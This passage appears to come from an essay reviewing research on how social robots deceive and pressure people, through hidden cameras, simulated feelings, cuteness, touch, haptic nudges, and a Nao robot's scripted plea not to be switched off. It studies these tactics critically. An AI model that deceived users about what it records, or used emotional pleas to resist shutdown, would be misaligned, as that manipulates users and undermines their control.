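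A robot's eyes can mislead people without anyone telling a lie. People use gaze to judge who can see them, so a host may hide unpaid bills when a visitor turns to the window. Humanlike features trigger such expectations automatically. But a robot's main camera may be in its chest, it may see in infrared, and it may store whatever it sees. Its eyes suggest that it sees only where it looks, so anyone who relies on them for privacy may wrongly think they are unobserved. As Danaher reports, Leong and Selinger want robots to signal clearly what they are doing and where they differ from people.

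Danaher thinks hidden state deception is worse in a companion robot than in other devices that spy on people. He borrows the philosopher Avishai Margalit's distinction between thin relations, such as a sale, and thick ones, such as friendship, which carry duties of loyalty. A company that sells a robot as a friend, and designs it to laugh with its owner and share her daily life, invites her to expect loyalty. Danaher calls it betrayal when such a robot secretly serves someone else's interests.

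He points out an odd consequence of his argument. If every bond with a robot is fake, there is no thick relation to betray, so the special wrong of betrayal depends on taking the robot's friendliness more or less at face value. People who find that hard to accept could follow another of his suggestions and hold the companies behind robots to the duties that lawyers owe their clients. These duties require loyalty but not friendship, though they currently cover only a narrow range of professional relationships.

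### How people judge the three types

In *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* (2024), Rosero and colleagues tested whether the public sees these behaviours as philosophers do. They analysed answers from 498 adults recruited online, each of whom read one of three short stories.

In the story about external state deception, Maria has late-stage Alzheimer's disease and asks her home robot when her husband will be back. He died about three years ago, but she cannot remember it. The robot tells her he will be home soon. In the hidden state story, Alex rents a holiday house in an area with recent robberies. A housekeeping robot there appears only to clean, but it also records video, including while Alex is in the house.

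In the superficial state story, researchers introduce a robot into a home goods shop to study relationships at work. While helping an employee called Anita carry a couch, the robot says it will be "feeling really sore tomorrow". Anita is concerned, tells it to stop, and asks another worker to take over.

Participants first rated how much they approved of the robot's behaviour, from −100 to +100. They then said whether it was deceptive (yes, no or not sure) and rated how deceptive it was from 0 to 100. They also answered open questions about which behaviour they had in mind, how they would justify it, and whether anyone else in the story had been deceptive.

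| Story | Mean deceptiveness | Mean approval | Answered "yes, deceptive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria (external) | 62.4 | 22.7 | 93 of 169 |
| Alex (hidden) | 78.3 | −74.6 | 117 of 161 |
| Anita (superficial) | 60.4 | −39.3 | 92 of 166 |

(The published group sizes add up to 496, two short of the stated total.)

People rated the lie to Maria and the complaint to Anita as about equally deceptive, but approval differed by 62 points. Their justifications suggest that they considered the purpose of a deception as well as how deceptive it was. For Maria's robot, 58 percent gave one of the common reasons, which were preventing harm and sparing her feelings. Only 27 percent gave a common reason for Anita's robot, nearly all of them saying that it was trying to bond with its colleagues, and 24 percent gave one for the robot that filmed Alex. Fifty-eight participants said outright that nothing could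 justify the filming, compared with ten for the lie to Maria.

Blame also varied by story. In Alex's story, 111 participants said that the owner or manager of the house had been deceptive too, and 16 named the robot's programmer or maker. Only a fifth saw the robot alone as deceptive, compared with more than three quarters in the other two stories. Participants who blamed someone else in those two stories most often named the programmer or developer (36 in Maria's story and 21 in Anita's). Seventeen blamed Anita or her co-workers, and just one blamed the researchers, who had put the robot in the shop. If that pattern holds for products, a company that makes a robot feign pain may attract less blame than one that makes it spy.

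Rosero and colleagues had also predicted that Anita's story would leave more people unsure, because scholars argue so much about simulated feelings, but about a fifth of each group answered "not sure".

The stories limit what we can conclude from these figures. Each type of deception appeared in only one story, so the ratings also reflect the dementia, the robberies and the extra work for Anita's colleague. People might have disliked the filming just as much if the camera had been in a smoke alarm, which has no humanlike features. In each group, between 60 and 72 percent explicitly identified the behaviour that the researchers had in mind. The main limitation is that readers were told the robot could not feel anything, while Anita acted as though it might. The study therefore measures how onlookers judge deception, and provides little evidence about how the deceived person feels or what they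 do next.

Few experiments have had a robot deceive the participants themselves. A systematic review by Esposito and colleagues found 16 such studies from 2010 to 2023, with 2,663 participants. The largest study had 1,565 participants and the smallest had 14. One robot changed its hand in rock-paper-scissors after seeing its opponent's move, another denied its own mistake and blamed its human partner, and a third made a happy, surprised gesture at older adults even when they had repeatedly answered wrongly. Some deceptions reduced trust, while others improved engagement or performance.

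The outcomes varied too much to combine statistically. The review also covers only deception that researchers deliberately programmed and described as deception, so it can't show what happens when an ordinary robot pet spends several years acting pleased to see its owner.

### The dispute over simulated emotion

Sharkey and Sharkey (2020), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, argue that a robot deceives anyone who comes to believe that it has emotions and cares about them, even if nobody intended this. Other writers think deception has to be intentional. Tom Sorell and Heather Draper, for instance, see no deception in Paro, a furry robot seal used in therapy for older people, because it can comfort them without anyone trying to pass it off as a real seal. Sharkey and Sharkey reply that deception depends on what the deceived person believes. Some people with dementia mistake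 ordinary dolls for real babies and give up their beds to them, even though the manufacturer only meant to make a toy.

They think such deception can be acceptable, but is wrong when it harms people, and they describe two sorts of harm. First, people who think a robot cares about them may neglect human company, confide in the robot or buy what it recommends, and their relatives may visit less because the robot seems company enough. Second, people who overrate a robot's understanding may put it in charge of things it can't handle. A robot minding a child might not be able to tell whether the child wants scissors for a craft project or is about to poke them into a toaster.

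The evidence for these harms is uneven. Sharkey and Sharkey acknowledge that the risks to children are speculative, since nobody could ethically raise a child with only robots for company. They cite studies of children in Romanian orphanages and of infant monkeys raised with artificial mothers. These studies show the effects of severe deprivation, which is very different from having a robot pet while living with a family.

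Danaher denies that simulated emotion is usually deceptive. His view, which he calls ethical behaviourism, is based on the fact that nobody can observe another person's feelings directly. His partner, for example, can judge his love only by how he behaves. He argues that if behaviour is good enough evidence of feelings in people, it should be good enough in robots, even though they lack a biological body or brain. His claim is about what evidence justifies moral beliefs, and he leaves open what feelings are.

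A robot's behaviour has to be consistent and reasonably complete to justify beliefs about what it can do or feel. Painted eyes don't justify believing that a robot can see, but following people around the room and describing their clothes might. On this view, a robot that shows affection on some occasions and works against its owner's interests on others may be a false friend, while one that shows only a few signs of affection is merely unsophisticated.

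In *Are emotional robots deceptive?* (2011), the philosopher of technology Mark Coeckelbergh responds to three versions of the charge of deception: that the robot intends to deceive, that its emotions are unreal, and that it pretends to be a kind of thing it is not. He replies that current robots have no intentions and that designers mostly want people to accept their robots. On unreal emotions, he points out that few people object when a child responds to a talking bear in a film. He also doubts that "only a machine" is the one true description of a robot that someone experiences as a companion. He would ask for emotions that suit the social setting rather than authentic ones. In later work he compares such technology to stage magic. Sharkey and Sharkey grant that an audience can enjoy a trick while knowing it is one, but they doubt that this applies to very young children or to older people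 with cognitive impairments.

Musiał (2023) makes the main reply to Danaher in *Criticizing Danaher's Approach to Superficial State Deception*, arguing that behaviour alone cannot settle whether a display is genuine. In one of his examples, a person shows every sign of love but refuses to marry. One partner concludes that the love is false, while a later partner, treated exactly the same way, considers it real. Since the behaviour is identical, the partners must disagree about what best explains it. Musiał notes that Danaher has since accepted this kind of inference as one legitimate way to reason about a robot's moral status, but still treats behaviour as sufficient evidence.

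This matters for robots on sale now because people can often explain what they do. If an engineer can confirm that a robot whimpers because its software triggers a sound when the front door opens, sadness adds nothing to the explanation. Danaher's argument is more persuasive for a future machine whose behaviour is as rich as a dog's than for a palm-sized robot pet with a dozen sounds.

To make their case against a particular robot, Sharkey and Sharkey would have to show that users really believe it has feelings, and that this belief causes the harm. If an old man's family visit less because they think the robot keeps him company, for example, the harm comes from their mistaken belief, not his. Danaher would have to show that the robot's displays stay consistent when its owner's interests and the company's diverge. A robot that displays affection only until its owner's subscription lapses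 would fail his test.

Coeckelbergh says that people and robots must learn in each setting which emotional displays are appropriate. This gives designers little to check beforehand and leaves companies room to decide in their own favour. He also advises designers who want people's trust to avoid provoking accusations of deception for now, so in practice he is closer to Sharkey and Sharkey than his theory suggests.

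### Four levels of claimed humanity

Babel, Saunderson and Rismani (2026), in *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*, accept that humanlike design can mislead and ask how much of it a given use justifies. They grade a robot by how its looks, words and behaviour present it, regardless of what users may read into it.

A Level 0 robot doesn't claim to be humanlike or to have its own goals. Robot vacuum cleaners, delivery robots and search-and-rescue robots are Level 0 as long as they don't speak. A Level 1 robot may have a humanlike face or voice if it makes clear that it is a machine. Babel and colleagues want Level 1 to be the norm for most uses, including service robots and assistants that look up information.

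A Level 2 robot says "I", appears to have aims, and doesn't correct people who believe it does. Such a design needs a strong reason, such as helping children learn or coaching people to exercise. A Level 3 robot claims to have a self, with emotions, beliefs, desires and a lasting identity. Babel and colleagues would permit this only in rare, absolutely necessary cases, such as talking someone out of suicide or persuading a chemotherapy patient to keep taking medication.

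Every level also requires consent from the user or a guardian, and a clause in a user agreement would not be enough. Babel and colleagues suggest a conversation that covers who is involved, what the robot's goal is, which methods it may use and what could go wrong.

The levels are harder to apply than they look. One of the examples for Level 2 is an exercise coach that says "I believe in you!", although the definition of Level 3 includes claiming to have beliefs. A vacuum cleaner that announces "I love to vacuum!" moves from Level 0 to Level 3, then back to Level 1 if it adds that it was joking and can't really love anything. Babel and colleagues also classify robots from earlier experiments. A cleaning robot that calls itself "just a poor cleaner" and asks people to move is at Level 2, but it reaches Level 3 when it jokes that it would like to party with them afterwards. Hardly anyone would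 take the joke literally, whereas the appeal to pity might well work, so a higher level does not necessarily mean more pressure.

Babel and colleagues hold that a robot without speech claims humanlikeness if it expresses emotion through movement. That would seem to include Casio's Moflin, which can't remind anyone that it is a machine because it only wriggles and squeaks. Reminders may achieve little even when a robot can talk. Sharkey and Sharkey doubt that constant reminders would prevent attachment, and think they might spoil the comfort that some patients get from a robot pet. Babel and colleagues concede that Level 1 may not work for a tutor or a therapeutic companion.

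The framework permits the most in situations such as a suicidal crisis, but the consent rule is weakest there because a person in crisis is in no position to discuss a robot's methods. The person would have to consent long beforehand. The levels also don't account for hidden abilities, so a robot that regularly says "I am just a robot" while secretly filming the room could still count as Level 1.

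Babel and colleagues call the framework a preliminary draft meant to prompt reflection. It can do that because it makes a design team justify each humanlike feature instead of adding it by default. The researchers report no test of whether different people would assign the same robot to the same level, and a regulator or auditor would need such a test before relying on the framework.

### Knowing and still giving way

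All these accounts deal mainly with what a robot leads people to believe. Sætra describes a different case in *The Parasitic Nature of Social AI*. People may know that a machine is not alive and still hesitate to hurt it, or begin to care for it. He calls this partial deception and adds that people don't always enter into it willingly, because they are often unaware of the effect. The name is debatable, because someone who knows that a pleading robot feels nothing, but still hesitates to switch it off, has no false belief about its feelings to correct.

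Deception can also leave autonomy more or less intact. A woman may falsely believe that her robot seal enjoys being stroked, but if she strokes it mainly because she likes the fur, she would do so without that belief. Her autonomy would be reduced if she kept paying for a service she didn't want because she thought the seal would suffer if she cancelled.

Disclosure helps in the second case, because once she learns that the seal can't suffer, she no longer has a reason to pay. It helps Ruth much less if she already knows that the robot isn't afraid and leaves the camera on because she can't bear the whimpering.

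## Cute bodies, closeness and touch

Ruth felt sorry for her robot only after it whimpered. Other robots get a similar response before they make a sound, because they are small, round and big-eyed. The psychology of cuteness is much older than these robots. A robot that moves can also adjust how close it comes to people, and some robots can touch them.

### Baby schema

In 1943 the Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz described the baby schema, a set of infant-like features, such as large eyes and a rounded head, that prompt people to give care. Kawaguchi and Waller (2024), in *Lorenz's classic 'baby schema'*, went back to his German text and found a longer list than the one psychologists usually cite. It includes a domed forehead, eyes set low in the head, short thick limbs, a rounded body, chubby cheeks and a soft, elastic surface. Lorenz later added clumsy movement. He thought these features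 trigger care automatically, even when they appear in dolls and animals.

Most later researchers used pictures of faces and left out the features on the list that concern the body, its texture and its clumsiness. Casio's Moflin, a furry, lump-shaped robot that wriggles, would match those features well.

The results for faces are fairly consistent. Brosch and colleagues briefly showed people an adult face beside an infant face, followed by a target on one side. People reacted faster when it appeared on the infant's side, though only in the right half of their visual field. Glocker and colleagues altered photographs of infants to give them larger foreheads, bigger eyes and smaller noses and mouths. Adults rated the altered faces as cuter and said they felt more motivated to look after the infants. Borgi, Cogliati-Dezza and colleagues (2014), in *Baby schema in human and animal faces induces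 cuteness perception*, made similar changes to pictures of people, dogs and cats. Children aged three to six looked longer at the more babyish version, whatever the species.

It is less clear whether the response is innate. Kawaguchi and Waller cite a study in which babies aged three and a half months and six months looked longer at adults than at other babies. Researchers also disagree about when children start to prefer infants. One study puts the start before age ten, and another puts it in the early teens. The origin of the response hardly matters for a robot's owner, because adults do respond.

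Some evidence suggests that cuteness affects behaviour as well as ratings. In *The Power of Kawaii*, Nittono, Fukushima and colleagues (2012) had students do a delicate manual task before and after looking at pictures of animals. Performance improved by 44 percent after students saw puppies and kittens, but by only 12 percent after they saw adult dogs and cats. A visual search task gave a similar result. However, *Viewing Cute Images Does Not Affect Performance of Computerized Reaction Time Tasks* (2022) reports no such benefit, so the effect may depend on the task. Outside the laboratory, research reviewed by Kawaguchi and Waller found that shelter dogs that make more "puppy dog eyes" find homes sooner. Adopting a dog is a real commitment, although these dogs may also differ in other ways.

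*The 'Aww' Factor* (Perugia, Ankersmit and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of robots, used photographs of 251 robots and showed each participant about 50 of them. One group of 156 people rated how cute each robot was and how it made them feel. A separate group of 152 rated how much they would like to take care of it and how likely they would be to help or protect it.

Across the 251 robots, cuteness correlated at 0.94 with positive feelings and at 0.77 with the wish to give care. The lower correlation is more convincing because the care ratings came from people who weren't asked about cuteness. The same people rated cuteness and positive feelings, and someone who likes a picture will probably call it both cute and delightful. Robots that looked younger also seemed cuter, as Lorenz would have predicted, but how humanlike they looked made no difference.

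People disagreed considerably about which robots were cute, even though the group averages were stable, so a body that appeals to one buyer may not appeal to another. People more inclined to attribute minds to machines found the robots cuter and were more willing to care for them. Perugia and colleagues worry about this because young children and people with dementia tend to anthropomorphise more and know less about what a robot can do.

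### The case against cuteness

Cherie Lacey and Catherine Caudwell, researchers at Victoria University of Wellington, argued against cute robots in *Cuteness as a 'Dark Pattern' in Home Robots* (2019). They had studied small home robots, such as Jibo and Kuri, that companies were promoting as companions at the time.

Cute robots encourage owners to put short-term pleasure ahead of long-term decisions about privacy. In Victoria University of Wellington's *Emotional intelligence comes at a cost* (2017), Lacey describes the response to cute things as an emotional "hit" and compares it to gambling or drug taking. The owner feels the pleasure immediately, but the harm from sharing personal information comes later and may never become visible. An owner who is enjoying the robot therefore tends to share information without thinking about privacy.

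They also argue that cuteness takes away some of the user's conscious agency during the interaction. The response is so quick that, in Lacey's words, it "makes a detour around rational thought". Perugia and colleagues give the example of people who start playing with a robot on impulse and never properly consider its terms of service.

According to Lacey and Caudwell, the robot's design produces an emotional response so that the company can collect emotional data, and the same response masks the collection. They call this response a "powerful affective bond", a phrase that Alberts and colleagues quote. The robot's body can also physically hide the means of collection, as with the camera behind the eyes of Ruth's robot.

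Lacey and Caudwell also argue that a cute robot looks weak, so its owner takes the role of caregiver. The owner lifts it over the edge of the rug, teaches it names and forgives its mistakes, and so feels in charge. But the company writes the software, decides when to change it and may receive the data. Lacey and Caudwell think the owner's false sense of authority makes the company's influence harder to notice. People are usually less wary of something that looks weaker than they are.

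They had made part of this argument in The Conversation in 2017, writing that makers had "deliberately stunted or enfeebled" the new home robots. Some had no limbs, some could not speak and some could not move. Their claim that engineers could have built a robot that did everything seems wrong. Arms are expensive and climbing stairs is difficult, so a company selling a home robot in 2017 had good reasons to leave out both. Limiting a robot to meet a budget isn't a trick, even if marketing later makes the limitation endearing.

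Helplessness doesn't always serve the company, either. *Choreographing Trash Cans* (2025) discusses "weak robots", an idea from the Japanese roboticist Michio Okada. His rubbish-bin robot relies on passers-by to pick up litter for it. The robot steers people, but it really can't pick up the litter itself, anyone can walk past, and the result is a cleaner floor. This makes it largely unobjectionable by the criteria used earlier to tell manipulation from persuasion.

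### From liking to choosing

Lacey and Caudwell called their paper exploratory, and it reports no experiment. Their argument depends on babyish features making a robot seem cute, on cuteness making people like, care for or trust it, and on those responses changing what people agree to. The evidence is good that babyish features make robots seem cute, decent that cuteness increases liking and care, and mixed on whether it increases trust. Evidence that any of this changes what people agree to is mostly missing.

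Perugia and colleagues review the experiments on robots. The experiment closest to real behaviour is by Feng and colleagues, who filmed people spending a minute with each of five faceless robotic soft toys. A childlike shape and an infant's voice led people to do more caring things with the toys, but further realism added less and less. Two teams found that babyish features made robots seem more trustworthy, while a third found that they made virtual robots more approachable but no more trusted.

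Guo and colleagues found that cuteness made people more willing to interact with a service robot for entertainment or a friendly chat, but made no difference for financial advice or car repair.

This last result may mean that people set cuteness aside when something important is at stake, which would give Lacey and Caudwell less reason to worry. But it may not apply to companion robots, which don't present themselves as financial advisers. A companion robot can ask for the names and faces of everyone in the house as part of a game, and its owner may never become as careful as they would be with a bank.

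The claim about rational thought also doesn't fit well with Nittono's finding that students became more careful after looking at pictures of kittens. Nittono and colleagues concluded that cute images narrow attention, which might help with a fiddly task but make a notice about data easier to miss. This explanation is a guess, but it would reconcile the claim with the finding. An experimenter could test it by putting a consent notice beside a cute robot and a plain one.

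None of the experiments above measured whether people gave a cute robot more information, accepted worse terms or paid for longer. Perugia and colleagues say their correlations support Lacey and Caudwell's concerns, but they call for research on whether cuteness softens people's reaction to data leaks and deceptive practices. *Dark Patterns of Cuteness* applies the argument about cuteness to children's learning apps, and *When it's Cute but also Dark* (Stockman, O'Connell and Nottingham, 2024) applies it to the farming game FarmVille 3. Stockman and colleagues examined the game's design, so their study can show that cute features are everywhere in the game but not that these features change how players behave.

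Cuteness may also wear off. Lacey and Caudwell themselves wrote in The Conversation that its appeal is notoriously short-lived, citing the design scholar Jonathan Chapman's comparison of a cute object to a film that keeps repeating a brilliant opening line. The robots Jibo and Kuri both failed commercially. A study of service robots in travel, which Perugia and colleagues also cite, found that cuteness drew people's interest at first, but whether they accepted the robot depended on its usefulness.

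Even if a robot's charm fades, the risk to users may be greatest in the first day or two, when the charm is strongest and the owner connects the robot to the home network, grants its permissions and introduces it to the family. Those permissions remain after the charm has gone. To test this, researchers could give people the same robot in either a babyish or a plain shell, let them set it up at home, count the permissions they grant, and ask for the same permissions again a month later.

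### Second thoughts and new warnings

Caudwell and Lacey took a more mixed view in a second paper, *What Do Home Robots Want?* (2020). As *Choreographing Trash Cans* summarises it, cuteness encourages people to trust robots and form relationships with them, and the resulting intimacy makes the balance of power ambivalent. The weaker party can have a good deal of influence, as a baby does over the people it lives with.

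This view seems closer to the truth than the first paper's, and the evidence supports it better, but it is a weaker criticism of cuteness. Designers would have to avoid cuteness if it were itself a dark pattern, but if it only gives a robot influence, they have to answer for what the robot does with that influence. The same round face could then be harmless in one product and exploitative in another. Alberts and colleagues also point out that appearance is only one of many social cues, so a rule about cuteness wouldn't cover a plain robot with an appealing voice.

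Ryan Calo, a law professor who co-directs the University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab, raised this worry in a June 2026 article for The Wall Street Journal, *House Robots Are Coming—and They Will Be Dangerously Cute*. One of his examples is the Familiar, a furry, dog-sized robot. Colin Angle, a co-creator of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, designed it to form close bonds with a household. Calo describes it "ambling from room to room and logging information about its owners".

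Calo's main objection concerns control. Tech Policy Lab's *Human vulnerability to 'cuteness' could open door for robots, Co-Director opines* (2026) quotes him as saying that the problem with any technology at home is that "someone else designed and controls it". Cuteness matters because it makes people more willing to let the technology into their homes. According to The Robot Report, the Familiar processes data with AI on the device itself, which should reduce how much has to leave the house. But a buyer can't tell from this who will decide what the robot does after its next software update, which is closer to Calo's point.

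Robots shaped like animals may be bad for real animals too. Breeders have already given some dogs very short faces because people find them cute. In *The Prevalence and Potential Problem of Cuteness in Zoomorphic Robots*, Voysey, Baillie and colleagues (2025) compared the babyish features of robot dogs with those of dog breeds, and they want designers to consider animals' well-being.

### The seal in the care home

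The best argument for cute robots comes from dementia care. PARO, a robot that looks like a baby harp seal, has sensors for touch and sound, moves its head, flippers and tail, and coos. Philosophers disagree about whether it is deceptive. *Increasing efficiency and well-being?*, a 2023 systematic review, counts seven studies that found significant benefits for users' well-being, including less loneliness and better mood.

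In *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool to Improve Dementia Symptoms* (2017), Wendy Moyle and colleagues reported a trial of 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care homes. They randomly assigned each home to one of three groups. In the first, 138 residents each spent 15 minutes alone with PARO three times a week for ten weeks. In the second, 140 residents did the same with a PARO whose robotic functions were switched off. The remaining 137 received their usual care.

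This trial is unusually informative because the switched-off seal was just as cute as the working one. On video, residents given the working PARO looked at it more and talked more in its presence than those given the switched-off one, but engagement was the only outcome on which the working robot clearly did better. Compared with usual care, residents with the working PARO also showed more pleasure and less agitation on video, although scores on a standard agitation questionnaire showed no difference between the three groups.

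The robot's movement and sound held people's attention, but a soft, seal-shaped object seems to provide some of the comfort without them. A care home that wants to calm its residents could try the object first, since it needs no sensors and has no software that someone could change overnight.

Activity data from the trial are harder to interpret. *Effectiveness of Companion Robot Care for Dementia*, a meta-analysis, reports that step counts fell more in the PARO group, by day and by night. Fewer steps at night probably mean better rest. Fewer steps by day could mean that restless people calmed down, or that people who should have been moving sat still with the robot on their lap. Either would make the staff's work easier, which is a reason to check whether the robot is serving the people with dementia or the staff.

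*Effectiveness of digital technologies to engage and support the wellbeing of people with dementia* describes a ten-week programme with the robot PARO in which people with milder impairment and less agitation benefited more. The researchers recommended restricting PARO to people with low or moderate agitation, which would exclude those whom care homes find hardest to help.

*PARO Robot Interaction Decreases Pain and Agitation Scores in Hospitalized Older Adults* (Cacchione, Munsterman and colleagues, 2023) describes a later hospital trial of 87 patients with dementia, delirium or both. Forty-five had two one-hour sessions with the robot, and 42 spent the time with a research assistant. The main reported finding was that interaction with PARO reduced pain and agitation scores. Human company is a sensible comparison because critics of care robots fear that the robots will replace it.

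These benefits don't settle the question of deception, and they may depend on deception. In *Social Robots for People Living with Dementia*, Wang, Perugia and colleagues (2025) reviewed 26 studies with 558 participants and 21 robots, more than half of them modelled on living creatures, to find out which features lead people with dementia to hold false beliefs about a robot. They identified several candidates but concluded that the studies didn't contain enough evidence to confirm which ones do. The definitions of deception were also too loose to show when it was happening.

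This is partly because the robot was rarely the only source of the illusion. Thirteen studies reported how the people running the sessions talked about the robot. In eight, they explained fairly plainly what it was, at least some of the time. One staff member told a resident that PARO was a social robot with sensors in its whiskers. In five, they kept up the idea that it was alive, for example by saying that it loved the person or was trying to speak. A caregiver in another study got someone out of bed by saying that the robot cat was waiting.

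None of the 26 studies reported telling participants afterwards what the robot was. This may be less serious than it seems in dementia care, where caregivers already decide daily whether to correct a false belief, distract from it or go along with it. Wang and colleagues describe cases in which a kind lie spares a person distress. But a robot shifts part of that decision from caregivers, who know the resident, to its manufacturer.

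PARO seems very different from the robots that worry Lacey and Caudwell, because it comforts people without requiring anything in return. If the same seal recorded what residents said to it for a marketing company, they would enjoy it just as much, and the results of a trial that measured mood and agitation would be just as good.

### Coming closer

Both a robot's shape and its position affect people. The anthropologist Edward Hall used the word "proxemics" for the way people use the space between them, and computer scientists later built displays and devices that respond to where someone stands. *Dark Patterns in Proxemic Interactions*, by Saul Greenberg and colleagues (2014), examines how designers could abuse such systems. It catalogues possible tricks, drawn from existing products, fiction and imagined scenarios, but includes no measurements. It focuses on displays and similar systems,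 but several of its patterns fit a mobile robot fairly well.

In the Captive Audience pattern, a system detects that someone has to stay in one place for a while and takes advantage of it, as an advertising screen in a washroom does. A robot could approach its owner with a subscription offer when the owner is eating, is in the bath, or has just sat down and needs a walking frame to get up. The last case is especially troubling because a care robot may have more information than anyone about how long its owner takes to stand.

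In the Attention Grabber pattern, a device detects a person within range and does something unasked to catch and hold their attention. A billboard might show a sudden movement, while a robot can roll up to someone's feet and look up. The robot is harder to ignore because ignoring it feels rude. Reeves and Nass found in the 1990s that people apply social rules to computers, and the same tendency applies here. The approach may also be welcome, as many people buy a robot pet because they want something to come and greet them.

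Greenberg and colleagues named a third pattern the Milk Factor, after shops that put milk at the back so customers have to walk past other goods. In this pattern, a system makes people go to a particular place, or stay there, to get what they want. A reception robot might answer a visitor's question only while leading the visitor past promotional displays. A home robot might read out messages only when its owner stands directly in front of its camera.

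The Familiar can follow its owner from room to room, according to The Robot Report. A person at risk of falling might want this, so following is not in itself a dark pattern. It matters more whether the robot stays behind when told to, and whether it times its approaches to suit the owner or the company. An owner could check in an afternoon whether it stays behind, but finding out whose interests the timing serves would probably require comparing records of many approaches with the timing of the company's offers.

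### Touch

Psychologists have long known that a light touch makes people more likely to agree to a request, which some call the Midas touch effect. In *The persuasive power of robot touch* (2021), Laura Hoffmann and Nicole Krämer tested whether a robot's touch has the same effect. Their robot talked with participants and asked whether they were interested in a course. It touched some participants' hands as it asked.

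Participants whom the robot touched showed more interest in the course and found the touch fairly pleasant. Hoffmann and Krämer compare this with an earlier experiment by Shiomi and colleagues, in which people put more effort into a task after a robot had stroked their hand. The effect doesn't seem to depend on people starting the contact, since Shiomi's participants had to touch the robot first but Hoffmann and Krämer's did not.

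This evidence is stronger than the evidence for cuteness, because the researchers varied a single cue and measured the response to a request. The touch served no practical purpose and gave participants no information about the course, so it seems to have given them no reason to want one. But the stakes were low, since saying that a course sounds interesting doesn't commit anyone to taking it. Nobody knows whether a touch on the hand would also persuade people to buy a subscription.

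People don't accept a robot's touch in every setting. *Speech-touch integration for affective human–robot interaction*, a 2026 review, describes a study with the humanoid robot Pepper. People did not respond when Pepper only held out a hand or opened its arms, but far more did once it said "Let me shake your hand" or offered a hug. The touch made no difference to how likeable or intelligent they thought the robot was.

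That last finding doesn't contradict Hoffmann and Krämer's, because a touch can change what people do without changing what they think of the robot. A company that surveyed its customers only about a robot's likeability could therefore miss the effect. The spoken invitation gives people a chance to refuse, which they should have, but it also makes the contact more acceptable, which may make any later persuasion easier.

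In these experiments a robot touches a person, but with a robot pet the owner does most of the touching, by stroking and holding it. The robot can still respond in ways the owner feels, such as purring, trembling or going stiff. There is some indirect evidence about such signals, but it involves a phone rather than a robot.

For *Dark Haptics*, Chenge Tang and colleagues told 40 people at three university locations that they were answering a survey about a new campus networking platform, which was fictitious. Participants answered on a phone in a case that vibrated gently after ordinary answers. The last three questions asked for access to personal data. Half the participants felt three strong pulses, lasting just over a second, whenever they answered "No" to one of these.

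Seventeen of the 20 people in this group said "No" at least once and felt the alarm. Fifteen of them first felt it on the second question, where the researchers counted 15 changes of selection. Three people's final answer to that question had switched from "No" to "Yes". Nobody's final answer differed from their first on the other two questions.

Three people out of 20 is a small effect in a small sample, and nearly all the participants were students in their twenties. In the interviews, several people said they took the vibration as a sign that they had made a mistake, and one compared it to pressing a button that can't be pressed. Another switched to "Yes", realised this was not what they wanted, and switched back. Some said they became more hesitant about choosing "No" afterwards, while others became defiant.

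The phone misled users through touch by suggesting that "No" was an error. A robot pet would more likely influence its owner through sympathy. If it shivered in her arms each time she declined to share something, she would be unlikely to think she had pressed the wrong button, but she might feel that she had upset it. This could affect her more than an alarm would, because she wouldn't want to defy something she was cuddling. It could also affect her less, since a shiver is vague and she might think the robot was cold.

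## Pleas, guilt and reluctance to say goodbye

When a robot pet shivers in its owner's arms, she can interpret the shiver for herself, perhaps as a sign that it is cold. A talking robot leaves her less room for interpretation because it can say that it is frightened, that she is the reason, and what she should do about it.

Emotional pressure of this kind tends to build in the same order. The robot displays a feeling, the user feels responsible for it, and refusing then leaves her feeling unkind, if nothing worse. The sequence can break at any step, since she may miss the display, think she didn't cause the robot's mood, or feel slightly guilty and refuse anyway. Most experiments have measured whether people comply and asked about their feelings only afterwards.

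### A robot that asks to stay on

Switching off a machine is an ordinary act with no equivalent between people, so it is a good place to look for this kind of pressure. Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants…*, tested how people respond when a robot objects to being switched off. Their 85 participants, nearly all students and on average about 23 years old, each spent ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot, believing they were helping to test a new algorithm. They first worked with the robot to plan a week, showing it cards for activities such as swimming or going to a party, and then answered its questions, such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. An experimenter in another room secretly chose the robot's lines from a script.

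Nao was chatty with some participants, telling them it had once eaten a pizza as big as itself, and businesslike with the rest, recording each answer and moving on. At the end, the experimenter announced over loudspeakers that saving the data would take a while and that participants could switch the robot off if they liked. Nao then stayed silent with 42 participants, but with the other 43 it cried "No! Please do not switch me off!" and said it was scared that it would not "brighten up again".

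Thirteen of the 43 people (30 percent) who heard the plea left the robot on, compared with one of the 42 (2 percent) who did not hear it. Whether the robot had been chatty or businesslike made no significant difference to this choice.

Horstmann and colleagues asked all 14 participants who had left the robot on why they had done so, and some gave more than one reason. Eight felt sorry for the robot because of its fear, and six did not want to act against its will. Three said they had been free to choose, two wondered whether it would keep talking to them, two were afraid of doing something wrong, and one was surprised. One young man wrote that a good person does not put anyone or anything in a position to feel fear. Unlike the participants who were curious or afraid of doing something wrong, he went from the robot's display of fear to his own responsibility for it, and then to the belief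 that a good person could not refuse its plea.

People who did switch the robot off took longer when it had objected, 10 seconds on average against 4.7. The breakdown is odd, though:

| Robot's earlier manner | After a plea | No plea |
|---|---|---|
| Chatty | 6.2 seconds | 5.1 seconds |
| Businesslike | 14.4 seconds | 4.3 seconds |

Horstmann and colleagues had expected the chatty robot to be harder to switch off. They suggest that a sudden plea from a robot that had been businesslike until then confused people, who needed time to make sense of it. Times in that group also varied widely, so a few very slow participants may have raised the average considerably. People keen on technology hesitated longer after a plea, perhaps because they wanted to hear what the robot would say next, while those with strongly negative attitudes to robots hesitated no longer than usual. Hesitation therefore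 seems a poor measure of guilt, since it may also reflect confusion or curiosity.

People liked the chatty robot better, and those who liked it better felt somewhat more stressed after deciding whether to switch it off, although they were no more likely to leave it on. So a friendly manner can make refusing more unpleasant without making people refuse less often. Anyone who only counts how many people comply will miss this added stress.

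Horstmann and colleagues' figure of 30 percent is roughly the share of students who will do a robot a favour when it is no trouble to them, and 70 percent declined even then. Participants lost nothing by leaving Nao on and had no particular reason to want it off. On average, they placed the announcement about midway between a request and a free choice, though their answers varied widely. The plea also combined a "no", a "please" and a claim to be afraid, and the study compared it with silence. An equally unexpected but unemotional remark might also have kept a few people from pressing the button.

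### When someone else gives the order

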